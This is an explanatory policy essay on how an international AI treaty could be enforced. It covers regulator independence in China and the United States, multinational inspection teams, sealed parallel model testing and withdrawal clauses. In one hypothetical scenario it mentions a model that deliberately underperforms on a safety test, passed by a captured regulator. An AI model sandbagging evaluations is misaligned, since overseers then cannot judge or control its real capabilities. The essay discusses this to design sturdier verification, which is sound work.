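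### A regulator that cannot resist its government

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce it. They could shut down training runs, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. A vindictive government could abuse these powers, which is a good reason to make the regulators independent.

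One critic of the plan doubts that a regulator in China could have that independence. In the critic's scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulator at first does its job. Then central officials, local governments and companies press it for small favours. It under-reports a training run, then accepts the result of a test in which a model deliberately performed below its ability. Eventually a laboratory is on course to build superintelligence, and the regulator either hasn't noticed or is helping to hide it.

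During China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. That changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local officials. An AI laboratory that brings jobs and prestige to a province might receive similar protection. But central inspectors would not help if the central government itself wanted the laboratory to succeed.

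China knows how to regulate AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that China has built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, with compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. But those rules enforce what the Communist Party wants, and a treaty would also need the regulator to act against the Party's wishes.

The same failure could happen in the United States. If a president were determined to beat China, an under secretary who blocked the leading American model would probably soon lose the job. The three bills' grounds for blocking a model would not matter if officials chose not to use them.

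A regulator with its own budget and fixed terms of office can more easily resist political pressure, such as demands to punish the president's critics, but it may also find it harder to get help from the police, see intelligence about a secret project or make the army open a data centre. Officials who answer directly to a powerful leader can do those things, as long as the leader wants them to. China's pollution controls improved when the central government took more control, but the same concentration of power helps the Party to censor and watch people.

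The critic suggests aiming for competence, transparency and outside oversight in China instead of independence. Chinese agencies under the Party's direction work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in the country's civil nuclear industry. This approach could work for counting chips, because foreigners can check the figures themselves. It would be less useful for judging a model test, because so much depends on the tester, and it would not protect a Chinese scientist the regulator had treated unfairly.

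### Inspectors from several countries

A government finds it harder to hide an inspection result when the inspectors come from several countries. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and vice versa. Under an AI treaty, American and Chinese inspectors could similarly check each other's data centres, alongside inspectors from countries that have no frontier company to protect. Each inspector could report separately, so that a majority could not suppress an unwelcome finding.

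Model tests could work in much the same way. Institutes in two or three countries would test a model and seal their results until all had finished. A government that wanted to block a safe model would have to explain why its result differed, and one that wanted to pass a dangerous model would need the other institutes to make the same error. Conner leaves open whether the Trump administration's framework would allow companies to share models with foreign governments. If the framework does not allow this, American models could not be checked this way.

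Governments have reasons to resist inspections, since inspectors can be spies, and an institute that tests whether a rival's model can help with cyberattacks may learn how to carry them out. Host countries can also weaken an inspection team by rejecting its best members, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced nuclear inspectors working there. A treaty could limit the number of refusals, but few governments would agree to give up the right to refuse entirely.

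Foreign inspectors would mostly look for forbidden AI development. If they came across police tracking dissidents, they might have no authority to report it unless the treaty also covered government misuse. A broader mandate would help those dissidents but make the treaty harder to agree on.

### Leaving a treaty

A withdrawal clause lets a country leave if an international agency becomes abusive or the rules prove useless. Inspections would have to continue until the country's last day as a member so that it could not use the notice period to race ahead. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in a three-month notice period. A longer period would give other members more time to respond, but would also keep people under a bad agency for longer.

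Withdrawing from a treaty can also help an abusive government. A president might leave to escape the treaty's limits on surveillance while keeping the licensing law it required. Legislators could prevent this by making the licensing powers lapse on withdrawal and keeping the surveillance limits in ordinary domestic law. A government that left would then have less power over AI companies, but it would also lose the power to stop a dangerous model, at a time when other countries would have less reason to trust it and no right to inspect.
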